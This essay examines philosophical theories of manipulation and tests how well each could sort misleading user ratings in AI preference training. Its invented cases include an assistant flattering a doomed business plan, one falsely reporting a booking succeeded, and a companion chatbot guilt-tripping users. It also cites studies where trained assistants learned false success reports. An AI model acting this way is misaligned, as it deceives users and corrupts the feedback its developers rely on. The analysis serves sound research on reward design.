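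Peer pressure is the standard objection to the view that manipulation always involves a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Taylor, who hates drinking but lives in a fraternity because it is cheap, and feels that he has to drink to keep his room. Taylor may be right about what will happen if he stays sober. In another example, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats her lunch. She may be right to take the threat seriously. Neither Taylor nor Mark's wife needs to have a false belief or an inappropriate emotion.

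A defender of the trickery account could treat these cases like Hansel's sulk and say that the fraternity makes its approval seem more important than it is. That will sometimes be true, but if Taylor can't afford to live anywhere else, keeping his room really is important. The pressure then works by changing what will happen to him, and his judgement of the situation may be accurate.

### Pressure, and what it has in common with trickery

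If trickery can't explain peer pressure, perhaps manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King defended a version of this view in their 1986 history of informed consent. They describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. The doctor hasn't persuaded him, and hasn't coerced him either, because refusing wouldn't be overwhelmingly hard. It would just be awkward, and he would like to stay on good terms with the doctor.

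Trickery without pressure is the obvious counterexample to the view that manipulation is a form of pressure. Iago, for example, uses a misplaced handkerchief to deceive Othello, without threatening or pressuring him. Defenders can reply that pressure is only one kind of manipulation, which is all that most of them claimed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

Even this weaker claim needs more detail. A library that fines people for late returns puts mild pressure on them, but nobody thinks it is manipulating them. The doctor's pressure seems different, perhaps because his feelings shouldn't decide which drugs a patient takes. If so, the problem is that the patient is giving weight to something irrelevant, which takes us back to the ideals of the trickery account.

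One simple account is that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow took roughly this approach in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers most of Irving's tactics, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for such different things. Greenspan suggests that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion. Many real cases do combine them, as when a teenager nags for a phone and claims that everyone else already has one. But someone can also manipulate through misdirection alone or peer pressure alone.

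Noggle proposed in a 2025 book that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery leads people to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*, or weakness of will. A parent who knows that buying their child a phone is a bad idea, but does it to stop the nagging, makes the second kind of mistake. Noggle's proposal builds on his earlier account, which treated temptation as manipulation because it makes people want most what they don't think is best.

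Cohen has questioned whether pressure works through weakness of will. The patient who takes the drug to keep the peace may have decided, after thinking it over, that a good relationship with his doctor is worth an unnecessary pill. If he is right, he has acted on his judgement rather than against it. Noggle could say that this patient responded sensibly to an unpleasant situation and wasn't manipulated. That would protect the definition, but it would also exclude one of the cases that led people to think of pressure as manipulation.

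### Is the manipulator careless?

Klenk thinks manipulation is negligent influence. On his account, a manipulator chooses a method because it will work, not for its ability to show the other person reasons. He thinks most philosophers are wrong to focus on what manipulators are trying to do to their targets, and he suggests asking what manipulators fail to do.

Klenk's account explains cases that look very different. Iago drops hints because they will enrage Othello, and he doesn't care whether they reveal anything true. A teenager nags because nagging works. In one of Klenk's examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do, gives excellent arguments for protecting it and wins an election. The voters' reasoning was sound, but the politician would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had worked.

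Supporters of the trickery account could say that the voters made a mistake by acting on insincere influence. Klenk replies that this is close to circular, because it defines manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated. He thinks it is simpler to say that the politician broke a rule about how to influence people.

The account also allows people to manipulate without meaning to do anything bad. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks have neglected her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but Manne thinks that the presents are a manipulative attempt to do just that. Marcia Baron likewise argues that it is enough to aim at getting your way and be reckless about how you do it. (Whether something with no intentions at all could be careless in the relevant sense is a further question.)

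The job applicant in a suit is also a problem for Klenk's account. Most people dress up for interviews because it works, and hardly anyone does it to reveal reasons to the interviewer. Klenk can call this trivial, harmless manipulation, but then his account also counts a great deal of ordinary politeness as manipulation. Pressure raises another difficulty. When Mark threatens to hurt himself, he gives his wife a genuine reason to eat her lunch, and he chose the threat because she would see it as one. Klenk would presumably answer that Mark cared only about whether she ate. That seems right, but then we can't tell whether Mark was negligent just by checking whether he gave her a reason.

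Baron earlier treated manipulativeness as a vice, a tendency to influence others too much or in the wrong way. The opposite vice would be influencing others too little, such as by letting a drunk guest drive home. This account captures something about manipulative people, but it is too broad to define manipulation. Someone who keeps giving you arguments after you have asked them to stop is influencing you too much but isn't manipulating you.

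### Perhaps there is no definition

Given so many counterexamples, the search for a definition may be a mistake. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has *combinatorial vagueness*. People associate the word with deception, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct, interference with deliberation and appeals to impulses, but none of these is necessary or sufficient, and no rule determines which combinations qualify.

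Cohen's book develops a more detailed version. He thinks that to see influence as manipulation is to see the manipulator as operating a person like a mechanism. How well this metaphor fits depends on several features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

- the influencer intends to affect the person in this mechanical way
- the influencer gets into the person's head
- the influence exploits a psychological vulnerability
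- the influence isn't transparent
- its effects are unwelcome to the person
- it departs from what people would expect in the situation

Influence can have more or fewer of these features, and many of them come in degrees. Iago's influence has nearly all of them. The teenager's nagging resembles the clearest cases in that it exploits the parents' tiredness and is unwelcome, but it differs from them in being transparent and entirely expected.

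Cohen avoids the counterexamples to strict definitions by not trying to settle borderline cases. Two people could accept all the features Cohen lists and still disagree about the teenager because they give transparency different weights. Cohen wouldn't see this as a fault, since he thinks the concept is vague. Jongepier and Klenk defend studying vague concepts by pointing out that geologists study mountains without being able to say exactly how large a hill must be to count as one. But they also note that if no feature is common to all manipulation, no single reason can explain what is wrong with all of it. For example, sulking to get your way and comforting a friend might both be manipulation, even if only the sulking is bad.

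Other philosophers and lawyers leave open whether a definition exists and argue that we can often do without one. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence made people call it manipulative and whether that feature is a problem. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks it is enough to define approximately the kinds of manipulation that governments should regulate.

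### Why is manipulation wrong, when it is wrong?

Almost nobody thinks that manipulation is always wrong. If Tonya had hidden a bomb in a city and Irving could find it by playing on her guilt, most people would want him to manipulate her. Some philosophers say that this would still be wrong to a degree, but that saving lives would matter more. Others say that there is only a presumption against manipulation, and that it is fully defeated in this case, so Irving would do nothing wrong. Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation isn't wrong at all, while the rest is wrong to a degree but sometimes justified. Bluffing in a card game would be an example of manipulation that isn't wrong.

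Harm is only part of what makes manipulation wrong, because people object to manipulation even when it benefits them. Many philosophers appeal to autonomy instead. Sarah Buss has objected to this approach, and *Autonomy and online manipulation* also argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who says that a technology reduces people's autonomy needs evidence beyond the fact that it manipulates them.

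Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as things. Mills wrote that a manipulator sees reasons as "causal levers" that work equally well whether they are good or bad. Renzo adds that the manipulator uses the person's own ability to reason against them. This explains why discovering manipulation can feel like a violation, and why being manipulated can be worse than receiving bad advice. Noggle's later view, that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, does not easily explain that difference, since someone who buys the wrong car after misreading a brochure has also made a mistake but has no one to resent.

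Sophie Gibert rejects all these explanations. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), she notes that most philosophers try to explain why manipulation is wrong without appealing to any other moral wrong. Her alternative, the *Reductive View*, is that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right the person has against interference.

Gibert's argument relies on cases in which influence seems to make people reason worse without wronging them. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024), an unpublished reply, describes several. A shop assistant shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping to provoke a reckless shot. A police negotiator exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to make him surrender. According to Gibert, nobody owes the hostage taker an apology.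 If manipulation were wrong in itself, we would expect some trace of that wrong to remain.

Parmer answers that the police don't owe the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, even though locking people up is normally wrong. By taking hostages, he lost his usual protection against such treatment. This seems a good reply to the hostage case. For games, Parmer suggests that players accept conventions that allow taunts and feints, much as boxers accept being punched. The shop case is harder to answer because customers haven't agreed to a contest. Parmer points out that people disagree about whether such sales tactics are acceptable, so the case is weak evidence for either side.

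The Reductive View also needs a suitable right for every case that does seem wrong. Suppose Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, so that he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer thinks this answer is too convenient. Without a general theory of such rights, it isn't clear why people should have a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated.

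If Gibert is right, defining manipulation matters less, because we could ask directly which rights someone infringed. But philosophers disagree about rights at least as much as about manipulation. And a theory of why manipulation is wrong might not help us identify it, since some manipulation may wrong no one.

### Clear cases, and a dispute about the standard

Philosophers agree about the extremes, but no test for manipulation has won general acceptance. They agree that Iago manipulates Othello, and that someone who openly gives a friend true and relevant reasons, believes they are good reasons and wants the friend to weigh them isn't manipulating anyone. Between these extremes, the verdict depends on the account. Open nagging is manipulation for those who emphasise pressure or carelessness, but not for Susser and colleagues. Sound arguments offered cynically can be manipulation for Gorin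 and Klenk, but they needn't be for Noggle.

Philosophers also disagree about how to judge whether a belief, emotion or reason is faulty. Noggle considered three standards in 1996: the facts, what the target thinks, and what the influencer thinks. He chose the influencer's view, partly because lying works the same way. If I tell you something false that I sincerely believe, I'm not lying. He also argued that people can only be expected to follow a rule against manipulation if they can tell when they are breaking it. People can know what they think is true or appropriate even when they don't know what actually is.

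This standard has an uncomfortable result, which Noggle accepts. A racist who stirs up people's fear of their neighbours isn't manipulating them if he sincerely believes they should be afraid. Noggle condemns him for his racism, which may well be worse than manipulation. A sincere advertiser isn't manipulating anyone either, even if the advert is silly.

Hanna and Sunstein prefer to judge by the facts. On this view, the racist manipulates his listeners because the fear he creates is unwarranted, whatever he believes. But a well-meaning friend who frightens you about a danger that turns out not to exist might also be manipulating you. Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point, so ordinary usage may not settle the question.

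The two standards also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose Irving tells Tonya her train has been cancelled, thinking this is false, but it turns out to be true. Noggle's standard counts this as manipulation because Irving tried to deceive her. The standard based on the facts does not, because he gave her a true belief that she needed.

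## Can a definition of manipulation sort ratings?

Philosophers test definitions of manipulation on examples, and a developer can do the same with ratings. Each account becomes a rule of the form "discount this rating if ...", and a good rule discounts misleading ratings while leaving the rest alone. Seven cases bring out most of the difficulties:

1. The bakery praise. An assistant praises the bakery plan and leaves out the rent, which the business can't afford. The man believes the praise and presses thumbs-up.
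2. The false booking. An assistant fails to book a ticket but reports success, and the user presses thumbs-up.
3. The condolences. Someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks if they could have done something differently. The assistant replies that things look clearer in hindsight, and that their grief shows how much they cared. They press thumbs-up.
4. The guilt trip. A companion chatbot answers a goodbye by pleading that it will be lonely, and the user stays for another ten minutes.
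5. The blunt answer. An assistant tells the man with the bakery plan, bluntly and correctly, that he can't afford the rent. He presses thumbs-down.
6. The smoking warning. An assistant describes vividly and accurately what smoking does to the lungs, and a smoker presses thumbs-up.
7. The pep talk. The night before a marathon, a runner asks for encouragement with no caveats, gets it and presses thumbs-up.

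Most people would probably discount the responses to the bakery praise, the false booking, the guilt trip and the blunt answer, and keep the other three. Some of these judgments are open to dispute. For example, the thumbs-down might be a fair complaint about tone. But a rule that gets several of these cases wrong has a serious problem.

### Five rules and their verdicts

Several definitions require the manipulator to intend something. The rules below leave intention out, because it raises special problems for AI systems.

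| Account | Discount the rating if ... | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | the answer influenced the user in a way they didn't notice and couldn't easily have noticed | how the answer worked, and what the user noticed |
| Non-rational influence | the answer worked by something other than reasons | which part of the answer moved the user |
| Mistake | the answer won the response through a false belief, misplaced attention, an unsuitable feeling or a lapse from the user's own better judgement | what is true, relevant and suitable |
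| Pressure | the user responded as they did to avoid a cost that the assistant imposed | what the user thought would happen otherwise |
| Carelessness | the assistant gives such answers because they work, whether or not they show the user good reasons | why the assistant gives such answers |

The verdicts below assume that the developer knows all of this. For the carelessness rule, they also assume that the developer trained the assistant on approval and engagement alone.

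| Case | Verdict most people would want | Hidden influence | Non-rational influence | Mistake | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery praise | Discount | Discount | Discount | Discount | Keep | Discount |
| False booking | Discount | Discount | Keep | Discount | Keep | Discount |
| Condolences | Keep | Keep | Discount | Keep | Keep | Discount |
| Guilt trip | Discount | Keep | Discount | Discount | Discount | Discount |
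| Blunt answer | Discount | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Smoking warning | Keep | Keep | Discount | Keep | Keep | Discount |
| Pep talk | Keep | Keep | Discount | Keep | Keep | Discount |

The mistake rule gives the desired verdict in six of the seven invented cases, hidden influence in five, pressure in four, carelessness in three and non-rational influence in two. A developer who trusted every rating would get three right. The cases show where each rule fails, but not how well it would work on real data.

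The non-rational rule wrongly discounts the ratings of the condolences, the smoking warning and the pep talk because all three appeal to feeling, and it wrongly keeps the thumbs-up for the false booking because the user reasons well from a false premise. Adding Hanna's condition that the influence must make deliberation worse would keep the ratings of the three emotional appeals. But the developer would then have to know where good deliberation would have led, which is more or less what the mistake rule requires.

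The hidden-influence rule misses the guilt trip, since the user can see what the companion is doing. The pressure rule catches it but misses everything else. Combining them, so that either hidden influence or pressure counts as manipulation, much as Rudinow's definition does, gives the desired verdict in six cases, the same six as the mistake rule.

Cohen's account has no sharp boundary, which suggests reducing a rating's weight by degrees. One could leave out intention and give each response a point for each of his other five features: getting into the person's head, working through a vulnerability, lacking transparency, having unwelcome effects and departing from what people expect. By a rough count, the bakery praise and the guilt trip score 4, the false booking 3, the condolences and the smoking warning 2, and the pep talk and the blunt answer 1. If each point removes a fifth of a rating's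 weight, a thumbs-up keeps 20% of its weight for the bakery praise and 80% for the pep talk.

That order is mostly sensible, but it ranks a plain lie about a booking as less suspicious than flattery. Counting transparency double would rank the lie equal to the guilt trip. Cohen's theory doesn't settle whether to do this, and he would say it shouldn't, but a developer still has to pick some numbers.

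### Would the rating survive disclosure?

In a more promising version of the hidden-influence account, the developer asks whether the user would still give the same rating if they knew how the answer had influenced them, rather than whether they noticed the influence. This *disclosure test* lets the user decide whether the rating stands, so the developer apparently doesn't need a theory of what is good for people.

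It handles the gentler cases well. The pet owner would probably still be grateful after learning that the assistant had chosen to dwell on their love for the animal. The runner asked for the pep talk, so they have nothing to discover. The person who was told about the booking would withdraw the thumbs-up.

The test may even catch the guilt trip. The user knows that the companion behaves as if it wants them to stay, but they may not know that the pleading is a tactic that keeps people talking, or that the companion probably won't be lonely. Someone who learned this might feel free to leave.

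One difficulty is that some acceptable influence works only if people don't know about it in advance. The friend in Greenspan's example, who steers a depressed person towards cheerful subjects, would spoil the effect by announcing the plan, and explaining a joke beforehand would spoil it too. So the developer should ask what users would think of the influence afterwards, and shouldn't require that it would still have worked if they had known in advance.

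Deciding what to disclose is a more serious difficulty. Suppose 100 people press thumbs-up after an assistant praises their business plans, and 70 of the plans deserve the praise. The developer then tells everyone, truthfully, that assistants learn to praise because users reward praise. If 40% of the people with good plans and 40% of those with bad plans withdraw their ratings, 42 deserved and 18 undeserved thumbs-ups remain, so the undeserved share is still 30%. The disclosure has made people more suspicious without helping them tell good plans from bad ones.

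Suppose the developer also tells each person what the praise left out, such as the rent. Perhaps 10% of the people with good plans withdraw their rating, and 80% of those with bad plans do. That leaves 63 deserved thumbs-ups and 6 undeserved ones, so the undeserved share falls to about 9%. (All these figures are invented.) But the developer can write this fuller disclosure only after finding out which plans are bad, so in the bakery case the test doesn't remove the need to judge the answers.

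Disclosure also has the least effect on the people an answer has influenced most. If an assistant has convinced someone that the police are following him, he may read the disclosure as part of the cover-up. He would then keep his thumbs-up because the influence worked. Chan and Sengupta found that flattery can work even on people who see through it, so a user might keep a thumbs-up even after fully accepting the disclosure.

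The disclosure can also be true but slanted, as when a doctor mentions that 10% of patients die but not that 90% survive. A developer who wants to keep a profitable style of answer could describe it so that most ratings still count.

### Do Anthropic and OpenAI use this test?

Anthropic uses a version of the disclosure test, with consent in place of a rating, to define deception. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't agreed to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening".

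The same passage defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", which is closer to the view that manipulation bypasses reason. The problem with that view is deciding which emotional appeals to allow, and Anthropic's answer resembles the mistake account. Claude may appeal to people's emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant, so the smoking warning is allowed.

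The condolences pass too, since they are based on one of the constitution's examples. Claude shouldn't necessarily tell the grieving owner that nothing could have been done, but it can compassionately choose what to emphasise. The pep talk is allowed if both sides understand that it isn't Claude's sincere forecast. But Claude may not tell white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present, even though many people would forgive one if they found out. So for ordinary kindness, Anthropic's rule is stricter than a disclosure test based on what users would tolerate.

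Two of the five values in OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec bear on manipulation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency requires models to be truthful about their own knowledge, actions and doubts, while human agency is about leaving people better able to make up their own minds and act on their decisions. The first value directly rules out the false booking. The guilt trip does not make anyone better able to choose, as the second value asks. Neither value, as described, depends on whether a user would still approve of an answer after learning how it worked.

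An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), commits the company to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. A developer would still need a way to recognise what this prohibits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy. His main complaint, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Those are the cases where a developer would need a theory to sort ratings, since a thumbs-up for a lie about a ticket can be discounted without one.

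These documents are about how a model should answer. A developer could have an AI judge apply them to rated conversations, though how accurately it would do so is a separate problem. A broken rule doesn't show that a rating should be discounted, because the answer may have deserved its thumbs-up for other reasons. A rating can also give the developer very little information even when the model followed every rule.

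### The mistake rule needs someone who knows better

The mistake rule did best on the seven cases because the descriptions included the facts, for example that the business can't afford the rent, that the booking failed and that the smoking warning was accurate. A developer's log contains only the conversation and the rating.

The rest is much harder to fill in for some cases than for others. The booking system shows whether a ticket exists, and medical research shows what smoking does to lungs. For the bakery, someone has to find out the local rents and estimate how much bread the man will sell. For the condolences, someone would have to decide how much guilt is suitable for an owner who missed the early signs of an illness, and it isn't clear what could establish that.

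One objection is that the mistake rule would work best when the developer already knows which plans are sound, which is when it least needs ratings. It could ignore them and reward the assistant for assessing plans correctly.

I think that objection goes too far, because the man's thumbs-up also reflects whether the answer was clear, friendly and a sensible length, and a developer who knows about rents may know nothing about these. The developer could also check only a few hundred plans, estimate how much undeserved praise raises the score, and correct the learned reward by that amount everywhere.

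Nor does it have to be certain. Let *p* be the probability that the praise was undeserved, *h* the harm of keeping a misleading rating and *l* the loss from deleting a sound one. Deleting the rating is worthwhile if

p · h > (1 − p) · l, or equivalently p > l / (h + l)

If keeping a misleading rating is three times as bad as losing a sound one, the developer should delete any rating that has more than a 25% chance of being misleading. A rough idea of which plans are bad may therefore be enough, although the developer will lose many sound ratings.

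The rule also requires that the mistake caused the rating. If the man pressed thumbs-up because the assistant corrected his spelling, and would have done so even if it had told him about the rent, then the praise misled him but didn't cause his rating.

Philosophers also disagree about whose view of a mistake counts. Noggle chose the influencer's view in 1996. By that standard, the assistant that Williams and colleagues trained might not count as manipulative, because in its written reasoning it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. If that reasoning reflected anything like a sincere view, the assistant would be like Noggle's sincere racist, who does something wrong but does not manipulate.

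A developer should judge by the facts instead. Philosophers worry that this standard counts well-meaning people who are simply wrong as manipulators. That hardly matters for ratings, because if an assistant gives an outdated rent figure by mistake, the man's thumbs-up still rests on a false belief and is just as poor a guide to whether the plan was good. This change makes the rule more useful, but the rule then detects misinformation from any source, not just manipulation.

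### Can something without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues' definition and Noggle's early account both require intention, so neither applies as written to an assistant that has no intentions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises this problem for the trickery account. The account fits a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages, because the fraudster intends to deceive, but it fits badly when manipulation emerges from the system without anyone intending it. The paper suggests that this unintended kind could be the greater threat.

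The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different designs for a platform and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. It could easily end up with designs that influence people in ways we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional and call this manipulation, or keep the requirement and say that it isn't. As a middle course, Sven Nyholm calls such influences "manipulation-like". We could also call a system manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

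"Manipulative machines", a chapter by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), explores ways to define manipulation without requiring intention. It starts from accounts such as Barnhill's, which describe what manipulation does to its target, but those accounts alone count too many things as manipulation. In one example, Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but nobody would say that it manipulated her.

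Pepp and colleagues therefore add a necessary condition. Behaviour counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence on this person or on others relevantly like them. Facebook's advertising system meets this condition, since it chooses an advert partly because adverts like it tend to get clicks. The mud doesn't, since the fact that cracks frighten people is no part of why it looks like one.

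Preference training meets this condition almost by design. It makes a kind of answer more common to the extent that people reward it, so if praise becomes more frequent during training, part of the reason is that praise tends to please people. A developer can look for this by comparing how often the assistant praises weak plans before and after training, without needing a view on what the assistant wants.

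Suppose that an airline's system wrongly reports that a booking succeeded, the assistant passes this on, and the user presses thumbs-up. Under the condition that Pepp and colleagues propose, this does not count as manipulation, just as the mud did not. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the assistant reported success because such reports had earned high ratings. Neither thumbs-up is evidence that the user has a ticket, and a developer who could identify them would discount both. However, a behaviour that training has already favoured will probably keep spreading, whereas a random glitch affects the ratings of good and bad answers alike.

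Developers can use the condition to decide which feedback to examine first, but it isn't enough to decide which feedback to discount, since clear explanations and good jokes also become more common because people like them.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, takes a similar approach to false beliefs, using a definition based on the study of animal signals. We can see that a cuckoo chick's begging deceives the warbler without knowing what the chick intends. Pepp and colleagues suggest asking what purpose a concept of manipulation should serve, then choosing the concept that serves it best. One purpose they give is preventing repeated, systematic harm. If the purpose is to decide which ratings to trust, though, the best concept might include the airline's glitch, and then it is doubtful whether we should still call it manipulation.

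In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) defines what it is to be manipulated, rather than what it is to manipulate. On his account, a person is manipulated when an injustice explains their behaviour in the right way. Othello would still have been manipulated if Iago had been a robot. If a bad dream had made him distrust his wife, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated.

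This definition seems well suited to ratings, because pressing a button is something the user does. The false booking violated the user's entitlement to the truth, and that violation explains the thumbs-up. The developer can ignore the assistant's state of mind. But the developer now needs a list of what assistants owe people, and has to decide, for example, whether the man is entitled to hear about the rent if he didn't ask. Klenk also points out that manipulated behaviour needn't look different from other behaviour, and this applies to a thumbs-up too.

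### When every rating fails the test

Klenk's carelessness account also avoids the problem of intention, since something can lack concern for people's reasons without intending anything. But the account itself leads to the same verdict on every positive response in the table.

When training uses approval alone, an answer becomes more likely if its predicted rating is high. Showing the user good reasons matters only if it affects the rating. An assistant that learned to warn smokers accurately because they rated the warnings highly is in much the same position as the politician in Klenk's example, who argues well for the environment only to win votes. By Klenk's standard, the accurate warning and the false booking are both careless influence.

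This may well be right as a criticism of the training method, but it does not help sort ratings. If a developer halves the weight of every vote in the original bakery comparison, the 75 votes for praise and 25 for the answer about the rent become 37.5 and 12.5. The ratio is still three to one, so the reward model still gives praise a lead of 1.10. Discounting every rating equally makes a difference only if the developer combines the ratings with another signal, which then counts for more.

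One way to get a more discriminating rule out of the account is to apply it to types of signal instead of single ratings. Suppose a developer pays annotators to check the facts and to prefer answers that give people good grounds for their decisions. An assistant trained on their choices also learns to win approval, but largely by giving reasons. A heart that a user presses in passing has a much weaker connection with reasons. Klenk's account would then support giving more weight to the annotators than to the hearts, which is a choice developers face, but it wouldn't identify which individual hearts to discount.

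The other way is to ask whether the assistant would give the same answer if nobody had rewarded it for being liked. No developer of a major assistant is known to train on approval alone, so a developer could train one version with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one without, then compare their answers. If both versions warn the smoker, approval isn't the reason for the warning, but if only the version trained on ratings praises the bakery plan, the praise is suspect. A similar comparison would identify the needless goodbyes that Meta's assistant learned from users' heart reactions.

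It would also pick out every improvement the assistant had learned from users. If people reward plain language, the version trained on thumbs may be the only one that writes plainly, and someone still has to judge that plain language is good and needless farewells aren't. But the comparison narrows the search, and it takes less work than checking the rent for every bakery.

### The unfair thumbs-down

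None of the five rules discounts the thumbs-down for the blunt answer. The assistant hid nothing, applied no pressure and gave the man a true belief that he needed. Even if training had made the assistant careless in Klenk's sense, its influence on him didn't win the rating, because the rating was negative. Theories of manipulation describe what is wrong with an influence, and here the fault, if there is one, lies in how the man received good advice.

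Unfair negative ratings can undo the benefit of discounting unfair positive ones. Suppose 100 people receive praise for a bad plan, and 75 press thumbs-up. Another 100 receive an honest answer, and only 40 press thumbs-up. The developer correctly identifies 30 of the thumbs-ups for praise as manipulated and deletes them. Praise now has 45 thumbs-ups out of 70 ratings, or 64%, still far above the honest answer's 40%. To rank the honest answer higher only by deleting thumbs-ups for praise, the developer would have to delete at least 59 of the 75.

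Something like this happens in practice. Meta's users, for example, withheld hearts from proper refusals. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to point out things people might not want to hear, so a Claude model that obeys will get some undeserved thumbs-downs. If Anthropic trained on those ratings without correction, it would discourage behavior it had asked for.

This problem is less serious with comparisons. When an annotator chooses praise over the answer about the rent, one vote rewards the praise and penalises the honesty, so deleting it removes both effects. But a vote can still penalise honesty when the preferred answer hasn't manipulated anybody. For example, an annotator might prefer a vague answer to a blunt one just because the blunt one stings.

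A defender of the manipulation approach could reply that the manipulation happened in an earlier conversation. Perhaps the same assistant told the man last week that his plan was brilliant, and he presses thumbs-down because he now expects praise. Earlier manipulation may well help explain some thumbs-downs, but it can't explain them all, because honest advice disappointed plenty of people before chatbots existed.

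The other reply is to broaden the mistake rule to discount any rating that rests on a mistake, whoever caused it. The man gave a thumbs-down because he wrongly thinks his plan is sound, so the broader rule discounts his rating. This rule gives the desired verdict in all seven cases, but it does so by dropping the requirement that the assistant did something to the user, which every theory of manipulation includes.

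It also shouldn't lead the developer to relabel the rating automatically. The man may have two complaints, that the answer was wrong and that it was rude, and the second may be fair. Changing his thumbs-down to a thumbs-up would teach the assistant that rudeness is welcome, and deleting it would lose the complaint about tone. Asking users about accuracy and tone separately would help more than any theory.

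### What would a better-informed user say?

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney offers a definition that fits this broader rule. He argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. On his account, a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Roughly, people in these conditions are better informed than usual, though not all-knowing, and better able to think the matter over. The definition does not refer to what the AI system intends.

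Tarsney's account is about statements, but a developer could adapt it to ratings, which are choices, by discounting a rating to the extent that the user would have rated differently in better conditions. In such conditions, the person with the false booking would have pressed thumbs-down, and the companion's user would probably have said goodbye and left. The smoker would have been just as grateful. The man who received the blunt answer might have withdrawn his thumbs-down if he had seen the rents and had a night to get over the disappointment. The adapted rule covers this last case because it depends on the difference between his actual rating and the one he would have given, and doesn't require a manipulative act.

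It is also practical, because a developer can estimate the difference without examining anyone's reasons. The developer could randomly assign some annotators to read a neutral page about local rents before they compare the two answers. Suppose 75% of the others choose praise, but only 40% of those who read the page do. The lead for praise is ln(75/25), or about 1.10, in the first group and ln(40/60), or about −0.41, in the second. Not knowing about the rent therefore added about 1.50 to the lead for praise, and the developer can subtract that amount without knowing which votes were mistaken. Showing the page before the answers also avoids asking people to reassess something that has already persuaded them.

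Tarsney recommends "defensive systems" that would, among other things, add context to AI-generated statements. Users with such a system would give their ordinary ratings under conditions closer to semi-ideal.

Someone still has to decide what goes on the page. Local rents are clearly relevant to a bakery, but a page that also listed how many new bakeries fail would lower people's opinion of sound plans too. The more the developer controls the information, the more the "better-informed" rating reflects the developer's view. This is the problem of slanted disclosure again, though random assignment at least lets the developer try several pages and see how much the result depends on the wording.

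People don't always rate better with more information, either. If a vet told the grieving owner that an appointment one week earlier would have saved the animal, the owner might find the condolences hollow and take back the thumbs-up. That doesn't seem to make the condolences manipulative. Anthropic's constitution allows someone with a serious diagnosis to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed, and the runner explicitly asked for no caveats. The semi-ideal conditions therefore have to respect people's informed wishes not to know certain things. This amendment is reasonable, but a developer can't tell from a thumbs-up who has such a wish.

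Suppose instead that the man has seen the rents, knows that the bakery will fail and wants an hour of encouragement after a miserable week. He gets it and presses thumbs-up. He would press it again if he had every relevant fact and plenty of time to think, so the comparison makes no difference in his case.

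## Is an unmanipulated rating evidence of benefit?

A rating can be free of manipulation and still not show whether the user benefited. Suppose a man knows his bakery will fail and wants an hour of encouragement from an AI. Nobody lies to him or pressures him, so his thumbs-up is about as free of manipulation as a rating can be. But the hour may have given him rest he needed, or it may have taken time he needed to look for a job.

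### When manipulation helps and honesty harms

Manipulation sometimes helps people, and honest advice sometimes harms them. Suppose that all four of the users in this table press thumbs-up.

| | Harmed | Helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulated** | A man signs a lease he can't afford because an assistant flattered his bakery plan. | A woman stays away from an abusive partner because an assistant played on her guilt. |
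| **Not manipulated** | A runner makes a fracture worse because she and the assistant both mistook it for a strained muscle. | A smoker quits because an assistant accurately described what smoking does to the lungs. |

Theories of manipulation handle the bakery case best. The man believed undeserved praise, and it cost him his savings. The smoker's case is just as simple, since the warning was true and it worked.

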